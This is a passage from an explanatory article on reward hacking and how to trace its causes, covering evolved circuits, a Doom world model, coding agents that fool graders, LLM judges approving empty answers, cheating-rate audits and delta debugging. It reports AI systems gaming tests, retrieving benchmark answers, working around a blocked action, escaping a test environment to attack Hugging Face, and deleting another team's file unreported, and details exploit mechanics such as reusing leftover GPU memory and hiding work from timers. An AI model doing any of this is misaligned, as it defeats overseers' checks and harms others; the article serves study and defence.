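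Among the saved generations, Thompson and Layzell found the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all and compared it with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in settings that should have had no logical effect, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use. This made it even more likely that the timing depended on a physical property of the chip.

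Thompson and Layzell explained much of the circuit. When the high part of the wave ends, one group of cells starts to oscillate, and the first moments of that oscillation depend on how long the voltage was high. The other cells turn this small difference into a steady output. This works only if the signals between the groups arrive at precisely the right times, and the seemingly unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in a simulation had a similar effect to disturbing those cells, so the cells seem to fine-tune the delays, though how a cell affects a path beside it remains a conjecture.

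They never identified what stored the length of the high part, though they ruled out most of the candidates, including heat from the chip's own operation. Their best guess was a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip that slowly charged or discharged. Bird and Layzell's later paper still says only "possibly parasitic capacitance".

Even this incomplete explanation was useful. A circuit with so much feedback might work for days and then fail, which five-second tests would never reveal. But because the loops return to the same logical state every time the input goes high, Thompson and Layzell could conclude that such a failure was very unlikely.

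### PAIRED and the unequal forces

PAIRED, the training method with a protagonist, an antagonist and a task-setting adversary, depends on giving two agents the same task. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which introduced the method, defines the adversary's reward as

$$U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P),$$

where $\theta$ describes the task, and the two terms are the total rewards that the antagonist's policy $\pi^A$ and the protagonist's policy $\pi^P$ earn on it. An impossible task pays the adversary nothing, because both agents fail. A task that both complete equally well also pays nothing. Since the agents usually earn more for finishing quickly, the adversary does best by finding the easiest task that the antagonist can complete and the protagonist cannot.

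In the paper's maze experiments, the adversary placed the walls, the goal and the starting point before either agent moved, so both agents faced the same maze. In the robotics experiment that went wrong, the adversary acted during the episode. It could therefore make different choices for each agent, and its reward became

$$U^{\theta_A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta_P}(\pi^P).$$

This difference can be large even if the two policies are identical, provided that $\theta_A$ is easier than $\theta_P$. The adversary can then just push harder instead of finding a weakness in the protagonist. The researchers saw this happen, and training did not work.

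It is clear why unequal treatment earned reward, but not how the adversary told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues hypothesize that the adversary could tell which policy was in control from the robot's current state alone. They add that the antagonist might even have learned to return to situations the adversary could recognize.

If the hypothesis is right, a small initial difference could have grown by itself. Two separately trained robots will move a little differently. An adversary that pushed slightly harder in situations typical of the protagonist would earn more reward. The harder pushes would drive the protagonist into situations that the antagonist rarely encountered, making the two even easier to tell apart. Training a classifier to predict, from a single recorded state, which agent had been in control could test this. If the classifier did no better than chance, the adversary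 could not have been using the current state to tell the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues do not mention such a test.

The theory behind PAIRED makes the collusion less surprising. The proof that the method produces a robust protagonist treats the adversary and antagonist as a single player working against the protagonist. When the researchers prevented the two from coordinating in versions of the maze experiment, the results got worse. Coordination is thus part of the design, and it is useful as long as the protagonist and antagonist have to attempt the same task.

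The paper also reports a successful robotics experiment, in which the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step. Robots trained with PAIRED coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction than robots trained against an adversary that only tried to make them fail. Dharna and colleagues do not explain why this experiment succeeded when the other attempt failed.

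### Fireballs that went out

In the cases so far, the environment was either ordinary software or a physical device. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a *world model*, a neural network that imitates an environment, in this case the video game Doom. Developers use world models because running a network can take much less computation than running the real environment millions of times.

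Dharna and colleagues describe a system with three parts. One network compressed each image from the game into a short list of numbers. A second network, trained on recorded play, predicted the next list. The third part, the agent, was a very small network trained with an evolution strategy. Once the world model was ready, the agent could practice without the game, because each prediction served as the next moment of play.

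The agent was supposed to dodge fireballs that monsters shot at it. In some episodes, it instead moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Fireballs in the real Doom do not behave like this, so the agent had a high score for a skill that would not have helped it there.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain this in general terms. A world model is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data. The agent's unusual movements took it into situations where the model was wrong, and some of the errors happened to remove fireballs. These errors carried forward because the model bases each prediction on earlier ones. A normal game stores a fireball's position in memory and keeps the fireball until some rule removes it, whereas in the world model a fireball exists only while the network keeps predicting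 it.

"World Models" also notes that the agent had access to the world model's internal memory as well as its predicted images. The paper compares this to letting a player see everything stored in the game engine, and says this access makes it easier for training to find movements that disturb the model in ways that help the agent.

This explanation is probably correct, but it does not specify which movements removed a fireball, or which of the network's calculations changed when they did. No line of code deletes fireballs, so a programmer could not fix the problem by finding and changing one. The prediction comes from many learned weights, which also produce the walls, the monsters and the fireballs that behave normally.

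The exploit is much easier to detect than to trace, because developers can run the same agent in the real game, where the exploit will fail. The Q\*bert researchers could not make this comparison, since the faulty game was the one they wanted the agent to play.

### What decides whether an explanation can be reached

Access to the environment's internal state matters a great deal, and it is harder to get in hardware because measuring a physical device can change how it works. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits ran only while the oscilloscope was connected. Layzell suspected that the circuits were using it as a path to ground, so he simulated one of them with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, and the simulated circuit worked. In software, developers can usually record every variable without affecting the run. The PAIRED researchers used a simulated robot, so they presumably could have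 recorded every state and force, which suggests that access is of limited use until someone has time to analyze the recordings.

Repeatability lets researchers test one possible cause at a time. Some of Layzell's evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers loaded the circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so it did not need electrical noise from the iron. It failed when they set the switches in a different order, which suggested that it depended on some starting condition, such as leftover charge. Loading a circuit took less than a millisecond, so they could try each variation quickly.

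Physical systems do not always allow this. When Thompson moved the tone detector to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, although evolution restored perfect performance within 100 generations. The boundary between the frequencies the detector treated as high and low also moved when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Lohn told Salon about researchers who had accidentally powered their circuits through a faulty wire and lost many of the most promising ones when they fixed it.

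Although failed repetitions make it hard for others to finish the investigation, they are still informative. The effect of temperature, for instance, fits a timing mechanism that depends on the physical properties of the components. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) offers an open platform for reproducing the early experiments, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* presents a new evolved tone detector. But a new circuit on a different chip may work differently, so neither project can be expected to reveal how Thompson's circuit kept time.

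The kind of explanation available also depends on where the flaw is. In code, an investigator may be able to find a particular instruction or missing rule that caused it. For example, simulated hide-and-seek players learned to surf on boxes because a rule let them push themselves along even when they were off the ground. In a physical device, there may be no mistake. The copper tracks on Layzell's board were working normally when they picked up radio waves, and the useful discovery was that the score depended on something nobody had considered part of the circuit.

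Developers can read every learned weight in a network and still not know what any of them contributes. They can sometimes explain the network's behavior by comparing its inputs with its outputs. CycleGAN, an image-translation system that Dharna and colleagues discuss, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps back into photographs. Its training rewarded it for recovering the original photograph, and the recovered photographs contained details that the maps did not seem to show, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof. Without working out what each weight did, Chu and colleagues (2017) found that the system was encoding those details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that people could not see.

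## Cases in code environments and learned graders

A coding agent's environment is software and its work is text, so a programmer can explain most exploits by reading both. Noticing the exploit usually takes longer than explaining it. With learned graders, explaining the exploit is often the slower part. The agent's answers may be so absurd that developers notice the exploit immediately but still cannot say why the grader gives them high scores.

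### How a coding agent earns its score

If the task is to fix a bug, the grader may simply run hidden tests. If the task is to make a program faster, it usually runs the agent's code and a trusted reference version on the same inputs, compares their outputs and times both. When the outputs match, the result is

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{agent}}},$$

where $T$ is the running time. When they differ, the agent gets nothing.

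A grader that tests code, compares its output with the expected output, and times it can fail at each step. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs. The comparison is valid only if the agent's code produced the output, and the timing is valid only if the clock runs until the work is finished. NIST, the US standards agency, also warns that a coding agent's ability to run its own programs gives it many unintended ways to pass.

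Coding agents can leave evidence that the Q\*bert agent could not, because language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may name the flaw. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes an OpenAI model that wrote during training that the tests "only call main and check return", so it could skip the actual work. The paper also cites a benchmark in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. Developers can't rely on this evidence completely, because it is still unclear how well written reasoning reflects what a model computes.

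### Solutions the agent looked up

In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. According to Rogero, the auditing model classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

A copied fix still fixes the bug, so it was correct for it to pass the tests. The pass rate could not show where a fix came from, but the recordings could, because they include the step where the agent retrieved the solution. Explaining the exploit only required reading the runs, though with 731 of them, this was enough work that Cursor had a model do it.

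Recordings also contain attempts that never affected the score. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-browsing benchmark it was taking, then searched online for the encoded answers. Rogero reports two successful attempts and sixteen failures, and anyone looking only for suspiciously high scores would have missed the failures.

Understanding an exploit of this kind does not stop agents from attempting it. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, blocked certain actions involving GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Its agents then tried other commands to get around the block.

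### GPU code that was too fast

AI developers run most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), using small programs called kernels. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing kernels. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite kernels and kept the fastest versions. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones.

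By the time the newsletter Import AI (2025) covered Sakana AI's announcement in its February 24 issue, a Twitter user outside the company had examined some of the kernels and found that some of the results were bogus. Sakana AI apologized. *Hackster*'s article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check.

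The statement doesn't spell out the exploit, but *Kevin* (2025), a paper about training a model to write kernels, describes a bug that fits. It was in KernelBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks:

1. The grader runs the reference version, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory.
2. The grader runs the agent's kernel, which receives the same piece of memory for its own output. The correct answer is still there.
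3. The kernel does nothing, or computes only part of the answer.
4. The grader reads the memory, finds the correct answer and passes the kernel.

A kernel that does nothing runs very fast, and it can pass as correct by reusing a correct answer already in memory. *Kevin* fixed this by running the agent's kernel first, before there is a correct answer in memory.

It took much longer to find out how much of the reported improvement was real. The follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), appeared that September and shows kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that this reassessment lowered the aggregate speedup across 200 tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, so less than a quarter of the apparent gain remained.

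Developers can recognize some fake speedups without knowing anything about the trick. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends working out the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly do the job:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes $2 \times 4096^3$, or about 137 billion, operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. If a kernel's measured time is 0.05 milliseconds, either the kernel skipped work or the timer missed some of its run time. Comparing the measured time with the limit doesn't show which happened, and it won't catch an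 exploit whose measured time stays above the limit.

Some shortcuts are harder to classify. One operation the lab mentions averages the output of a softmax. Softmax turns a list of $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that add up to 1, so their average is always $1/n$. A kernel can therefore return $1/n$ without reading the input and always be correct. Anyone who knows the definition of softmax can explain the speedup, but it tells us very little about the agent's ability to write GPU code.

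Later exploits often targeted the timer. GPU work waits in queues called streams, and if the timer measures one stream while the kernel puts its work in another, the timer stops too early. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) sorts the exploits its developers saw into three families: hiding work from the timer, saving results from one timed repetition for the next, and altering the measuring environment itself. Its developers understood these well enough to write a countermeasure for each, but one version depended on how two pieces of software share streams, and someone who did not know that detail could have studied the kernel for a long time without seeing why the exploit worked.

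### Shortcuts that GSO's tests missed

In the GSO (General Software Optimization) benchmark, models try to speed up real software projects. A solution counts if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95 percent of a human expert's speedup. GSO's developers suspected that hacks were passing the tests, so they had GPT-5 review the solutions. GPT-5 received the tests, the expert's solution, the model's solution and a description of what counts as gaming. It gave several independent verdicts on each solution, and the majority decided. The developers checked hundreds of flagged hacks by hand while tuning this review system.

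On average, 30 percent of a model's attempts were hacks, and 18 percent were hacks that passed the correctness tests. For reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, hacks that passed reached 30 percent of attempts. The speed requirement removed most of these, leaving 1 to 5 percent. That was still enough to change the rankings. When the developers stopped counting o3's hacks, it dropped from second place to sixth.

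These hacks are easy to explain but hard to notice. One task involved fetching rows from a table, which is about 100 times faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The expert's code checked every number in the list, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's code checked only the first, middle and last. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program fetches rows 0 to 4 and returns row 3 where the user asked for row 7.

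GSO's tests included consecutive, reversed and random lists, which sounds thorough. But if a test shuffles the numbers 0 to 999, the chance that the first, middle and last all land in the right places is

$$\frac{1}{1000 \times 999 \times 998} \approx \text{one in a billion}.$$

Running more random tests would therefore not have helped much. Somebody had to read the code and think of a list that would break it. (Whether the model was gaming the tests or had just written a careless shortcut is another matter, and GSO's developers admit that the line can be surprisingly unclear.)

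The most elaborate hack came from o3, whose task was to speed up part of NumPy, a library for numerical work. The whole hack was an 18-line file that made Python load a different copy of NumPy and inserted o3's own fast function into it. The benchmark then timed that copy instead of the code o3 was supposed to improve.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero reports that the models had already been exploiting weaknesses in one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months, and that the company found out only when this activity caused a crash in early July.

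OpenAI then found and fixed the weaknesses the models had used and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to use the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after. OpenAI published a statement on July 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on August 26.

The Q\*bert researchers noticed the exploit from the score but never found the mechanism. OpenAI, by contrast, had no reason to investigate until the crash showed it where to look, and it then found the cause within days. Its first repair removed only the weaknesses it had found, while the models were still searching for others.

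### When the grader is a neural network

Developers can sometimes trace a learned grader's error to a particular part of its input, even though there is no faulty line of code to find. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills that each puzzle requires. The system was meant to collect puzzles covering every combination of ten skills.

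In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to its programs that listed skills such as tree traversal, though the code itself was simple and unrelated. The labeler copied these lists, so the collection seemed to contain varied puzzles. The source of the error was clear because the labels repeated the comments. The researchers fixed it by showing the labeler the code without the comments.

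The explanation was much vaguer in Rainbow Teaming, a project that searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Developers do this to find weaknesses before other people do. The search altered existing prompts and kept the highest-scoring prompt of each kind. The score was the probability a learned classifier gave that the model's answer was unsafe.

The search found prompts that made the model give unsafe answers, but it also found prompts that fooled the classifier into calling safe answers unsafe. The second kind scored highly too, so the collection filled up with attacks that didn't work. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the prompts had become so unlike normal text that they confused both the model and the classifier.

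That explanation is plausible, but like the one for the disappearing fireballs in Doom, it shows only why the classifier was likely to make errors, not which strange prompt would cause the next one. The researchers did not need to know what had gone wrong inside the classifier to replace it with a judge that compared answers with each other, which held up better.

Developers may also have several explanations and no way to choose between them. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano's team trained a language model too hard against a learned grader that rewarded positive sentiment, and the model started steering every story into a wedding party. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the people who rated the training examples consistently preferred weddings. Christiano suggested that the grader was poor at measuring sentiment and classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events.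 The team needed different ratings if the first explanation is right, but a stronger grader trained on the same ratings might have been enough if the second is.

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. In Rogero's summary, the company traced this to a grader meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which scored answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which spread the habit. This doesn't explain why a grader for nerdiness scored those answers higher.

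### Nearly empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of an unexplained grader, began with a failed training run. The researchers were training a language model to answer questions, using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and a correct reference answer, and output YES or NO. The reward was 1 for YES and 0 for NO.

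During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers tested the finished model on 5,000 new questions, 94 percent of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses correct.

The trigger was easy to isolate because the researchers could give a judge the same fixed reply to thousands of questions, without using the trained model. They tried ten replies, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Averaged across all replies and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B approved 66.8 percent of the answers. Better-known models did better on average but still failed badly in some cases. GPT-4o approved "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6 percent of one set of school arithmetic problems, and Claude 4 approved a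 blank space for 57.7 percent of a set of harder mathematics problems.

The mechanism is another matter. A much smaller judge from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B, approved only 12.6 percent of the empty replies, so the error is not just a lack of ability. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. They tested this by removing the question, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B approved the empty replies:

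| Set of questions | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR (mixed subjects) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The mathematics results fit the hypothesis very well. But the judge still approved half of the empty replies to NaturalReasoning when it had no question to solve, so something else must be happening. Removing the question also changes the whole prompt, which may simply make an empty response more conspicuous.

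Other results in the paper suggest that the hypothesis is incomplete. On AIME, the judge approved "Solution" 90.9 percent of the time but a blank space only 17.9 percent. It approved the Chinese word for "solution" 88.2 percent of the time and the Japanese word 12.9 percent. None of these replies contains an answer, so a judge that ignored the response should have treated them all alike. The same judge also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary responses, which it could not have done if it always ignored the response. Perhaps it relies on its own solution mainly when the response gives it nothing to compare, and some empty replies trigger this more often than others. Zhao and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to future work.

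*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a later training run in which a judge wrongly approved 216 responses over 500 steps, 200 of them empty. Shortly before the empty responses took over, the judge approved gibberish as the answer to a question about a number with exactly 16 divisors, and hallucinated the words "THE NUMBER IS 120". The number 120 does have 16 divisors, so the judge may have solved the problem itself, as the hypothesis predicts, but it may also have taken the number from the reference answer.

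Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem without knowing why it occurred, though they had to know what kind of response triggered the error. They trained a new judge with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and the label NO. It approved the ten empty replies at most 2.9 percent of the time on any set of questions.

### Current cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs with cheating for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic made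 the seven models with the lowest rates.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, meeting the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent was supposed to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

Very different problems can produce an average like this. A model with a rate of 8 percent might cheat in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or occasionally in all 25. In the first case, developers would probably look for two specific flaws. In the second, they would have more reason to suspect a general tendency in the model.

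Reported cheating rates also depend heavily on who does the audit and what they count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, a second audit found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1 percent of passes. These are shares of different things, for different models, so they don't contradict each other, but any one of them alone would be very misleading about the benchmark. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise treats its rates as lower bounds, because the institute's automated monitor may miss cases.

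These figures don't show how many of the exploits anyone could explain. They may also leave out the hardest ones to explain, because a monitor can only count cheating it detects. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The Q\*bert agent only moved a joystick, and every move was legal, so a monitor using that definition would probably have recorded its near-million-point games as legitimate successes.

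## Investigating the cause

A crash shows developers where the program stopped, but an exploit usually leaves the environment running, and the only sign of a fault may be a score that is too high. To find the root cause, developers work back from that score to the flaw. They have a big advantage over most debugging because training has already produced an agent that can trigger the bug.

### The steps of an investigation

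Most of the steps come from ordinary debugging.

1. *Save the agent, the random seed and the environment version.* Training keeps changing the policy, and someone may update the environment the next day. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so reusing it brings back the same "random" events.
2. *Replay the episode.* Developers feed the recorded actions back into the environment without the agent. If the score jumps again, they can leave the neural network out of most of the work that follows.
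3. *Measure how often the exploit recurs.* They repeat the replay with the same seed, then with different ones.
4. *Shrink the recording to its trigger.* They remove every action that the exploit does not need.
5. *Run the trigger on a second implementation,* such as another simulator or a physical device. If the exploit works there too, the flaw is probably in something the two have in common.
6. *Change one internal variable at a time.* This might be a timer or the position of an enemy. Everything else stays as it was.
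7. *Trace the code that awards the points.* A debugger can pause the program whenever the score changes and show which instructions led there.
8. *Predict a new case and test the prediction.* A correct explanation should point to another situation in which the exploit works, or to a small change that stops it.

The order can vary. With a coding agent, it often makes sense to read the grader's code first, because it may be short. With a learned grader, tracing where the points came from leads only to a neural network's output, so developers have to change the input and see what happens, as Zhao and colleagues did when they removed the question from the judge's prompt.

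Developers need to know how often an exploit recurs to interpret a replay that fails to trigger it. The Q\*bert agent triggered its bug in 8 of 30 episodes. If developers could not control whatever differed between those episodes, the probability of 15 failed replays in a row would be $(22/30)^{15}$, or just under 1 percent, even if their change had no effect. They would need about 15 failed replays to be fairly confident that the change had stopped the exploit, but only one if they could reproduce the episode exactly.

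Trying the exploit on a second implementation can quickly rule out a possible cause. For example, a player reproduced the Q\*bert glitch on a real console, which showed that the emulator was not the cause. A failure to reproduce the exploit is harder to interpret, because the trigger may have been slightly wrong. For a device like the evolved radio, the second implementation could be the same board in a room without computers.

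### Shrinking the recording

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, an algorithm that automatically shrinks an input that causes a failure. In one test, the web browser Mozilla crashed after 95 user actions, including key presses, mouse movements and clicks. The algorithm replayed different subsets of these actions and cut them to three in 82 runs, which took 21 minutes. The three actions were opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. The original bug report had also mentioned setting the page margins to 0.50, which turned out not to matter.

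Applied to a recording of an agent's actions, the algorithm works like this:

1. Divide the recording into two chunks and replay each chunk alone.
2. If one chunk sets off the exploit, keep only that chunk and start again.
3. Otherwise, replay the recording with one chunk missing at a time. If the exploit still works, discard the missing chunk and continue with the others.
4. If none of these replays works, divide the recording into twice as many chunks and repeat.
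5. Stop when every chunk is a single action and the exploit fails without any one of them.

Suppose that the recording contains 512 actions. In the best case, a single action is responsible and any chunk containing it sets off the exploit. The algorithm then halves the recording nine times, with at most two replays each time:

$$2\log_2 512 = 18 \text{ replays}.$$

In the worst case, no replay works until the chunks are single actions. After that, each pass through the recording manages to discard only the last action it tries. Zeller and Hildebrandt show that for $n$ actions this takes

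$$n^2 + 3n = 512^2 + 3 \times 512 = 263{,}680 \text{ replays}.$$

At ten seconds per replay, the best case takes three minutes and the worst takes about a month.

Most real cases fall somewhere between the two. Suppose that the exploit needs exactly two of the 512 actions, numbers 100 and 400. The first nine replays go as follows:

| Replay | Actions kept | Exploit works? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–256 | No |
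| 2 | 257–512 | No |
| 3 | 1–128 | No |
| 4 | 129–256 | No |
| 5 | 257–384 | No |
| 6 | 385–512 | No |
| 7 | 129–512 | No |
| 8 | 1–128 and 257–512 | Yes |
| 9 | 1–128 and 385–512 | Yes |

Half of the recording is now gone. If the algorithm continues this way and never repeats a replay, it reaches actions 100 and 400 after 57 replays.

The result may be longer than the shortest trigger. Two of the remaining actions might be removable together even though neither can be removed alone, such as a step to the left and a step back to the right. To be certain of finding the shortest trigger, developers might have to try all $2^{512}$ subsets, which is impossible.

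### Doing nothing instead of deleting

Deleting an action makes every later action happen earlier, which is a problem if timing matters. Suppose action 100 starts a timer and action 400 works only if it comes exactly 300 steps later. If the algorithm deletes anything in between, action 400 comes too early and the exploit fails. The algorithm will keep all 301 actions from 100 to 400, and the developers may conclude that every one of them matters.

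If the algorithm instead replaces each unwanted action with "do nothing", action 400 stays at step 400. The search ends with two actions and a 299-step wait between them. The developers can then lengthen or shorten the wait to see how precise the timing has to be. Zeller and Hildebrandt suggest a similar substitution for computer programs, replacing blocks of code with instructions that do nothing.

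Replacing an action with doing nothing can also spoil a test. A game character that stands still may die before it reaches the bug, and a walking robot that applies no force will fall over. Delta debugging allows for this by letting a test result be "unresolved" as well as success or failure. But many unresolved results slow the search, so it may be better to replace unwanted actions with safe ones, such as a scripted move that keeps the robot standing.

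Developers also have to decide what counts as the exploit. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed 1,000 random characters to a text-formatting program called NROFF, which crashed. When their test accepted any crash, the algorithm cut the input to two characters, but these set off a different bug. The shortest input it found that crashed the program at the same point had 60 characters. For Q\*bert, if the test checked only whether the score had risen, the algorithm might shrink the recording to an ordinary jump. A better test would also require the level to have ended and the score to keep rising afterward.

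When developers have one recording that works and a similar one that doesn't, they can look for the difference between them instead. A second version of delta debugging shrinks the working recording and extends the failing one until they are nearly identical. If every replay gives a clear result, this takes at most $\log_2 512 = 9$ replays for 512 actions. Zeller and Hildebrandt tested this method on a C program that crashed a compiler. They needed 59 runs to find a two-character difference between a version that caused the crash and one that did not, compared with 731 runs to shrink the whole program. The difference makes sense only in context, though, so a developer still has to understand the long recording around it.

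### Ranking possible causes

Once developers know what triggers an exploit, they still have to find out why it works, and a simulator may have thousands of internal variables. Software security researchers have a similar problem. Automated testing tools produce far more crashes than anyone can investigate by hand, and a program may run millions of instructions between the faulty one and the crash.

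*AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020) narrows the search by comparing runs that crash with similar runs that don't. The tool makes small random changes to one input that crashes the program, usually for two hours, to produce hundreds or thousands of variants. It runs each variant and records the largest and smallest values that each instruction produces and which branches the program takes. It then looks for simple conditions that are true in the crashing runs and false in the others, such as "the largest value this instruction produces is below 2."

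Each condition gets a score based on how often it predicts the wrong result:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_t} + \frac{N_f}{N_f + N_t}\right), \qquad \text{score} = 2\,|\hat\theta - 0.5|.$$

Here $C_f$ and $C_t$ are the numbers of crashing runs that the condition predicts wrongly and correctly, and $N_f$ and $N_t$ are the same for the runs that don't crash. A condition that is always right has $\hat\theta = 0$ and a score of 1. One that is always wrong also scores 1, because its opposite is always right. A condition that is right half the time scores 0.

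The same calculation would work for an exploit, with a jump in the game score in place of a crash. Suppose someone had recorded the game's memory in the 30 Q\*bert episodes, and some value was zero in all eight high-scoring episodes and in one of the other 22. Then $\hat\theta$ would be $\frac{1}{2}(0 + \frac{1}{22}) \approx 0.023$, and the condition that this value is zero would score 0.95. Blazytko and colleagues keep conditions that score at least 0.9, so this one would be worth investigating. Thirty episodes is a small sample, but delta debugging produces many more as a by-product, since every replay either triggers the exploit or narrowly fails to.

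A condition can score highly without being a cause. For example, the points counter would perfectly separate the two groups of Q\*bert episodes. When conditions have equal scores, the tool ranks them by how early they become true, because a cause has to come before its effects.

Blazytko and colleagues tested the tool on 25 bugs, one of which had no single fix to compare with. For 16 of the other 24, a developer working down the ranked list would have read fewer than ten lines of code before reaching the location of the real fix. One bug in a Ruby interpreter had taken an expert several days to diagnose. It crashed the interpreter when a program replaced a type of error with ordinary text. The tool pointed to where the fix belonged and gave the condition that a type number was below 17. In that interpreter, text is type 16 and errors are type 18.

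The worst result was for a bug in Python, where the developer would have had to read 141 lines. Of the 50 highest-ranked conditions, 43 had nothing to do with the bug, though the best condition had a perfect score. Most of these 43 concerned how Python manages memory, which happened to differ between the two groups of runs. According to Blazytko and colleagues, many such errors occur when the variants are not diverse enough.

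Later tools are meant to show how the possible causes connect. *KernelRCA* (2026) describes one that builds a chain of the instructions leading to a memory error. The tool diagnosed 54 such errors in Linux, and its reports helped people understand and fix the bugs.

### Testing an explanation

Zeller and Hildebrandt argue that analyzing a program can rule out causes, but that only an experiment in which changing something makes the failure disappear can prove that it matters. Even then, developers may have found only one of several conditions that the failure depends on. The compiler in the earlier example had 31 optional settings, and turning them all on stopped the crash. It took seven tests to find one setting that prevented the crash by itself, and seven more to find another. Zeller and Hildebrandt still could not say where in the compiler's code the fault was.

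ChildOfCv's theory that Q\*bert writes Coily's position over the bonus timer shows what more demanding tests would look like. Besides watching the timer, developers could try three things in an emulator:

- They could block only the instruction that writes Coily's position there. The timer should then run out and the level should end.
- They could make the same change during normal play. It should have no effect, because Coily is still on the pyramid and the game stores his position elsewhere. If the game breaks, the change did more than they intended.
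- They could put Coily just above the bottom row when the level ends, with his next square already chosen, but without using the agent's moves. If the theory is right, he should still make the double move that overwrites the timer.

The last test is the most informative because nobody used that case to build the theory. It also shows why developers should write down a prediction before they run a test. If the timer were overwritten but the game still moved on to the next level, they would be tempted to add a detail to make the theory fit. That detail might be correct, but it would need its own test.

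An explanation should also account for the times when the exploit fails. Even if every test came out as predicted, the theory would still not explain the pause before the first jump, so the mechanism might be right but incomplete.

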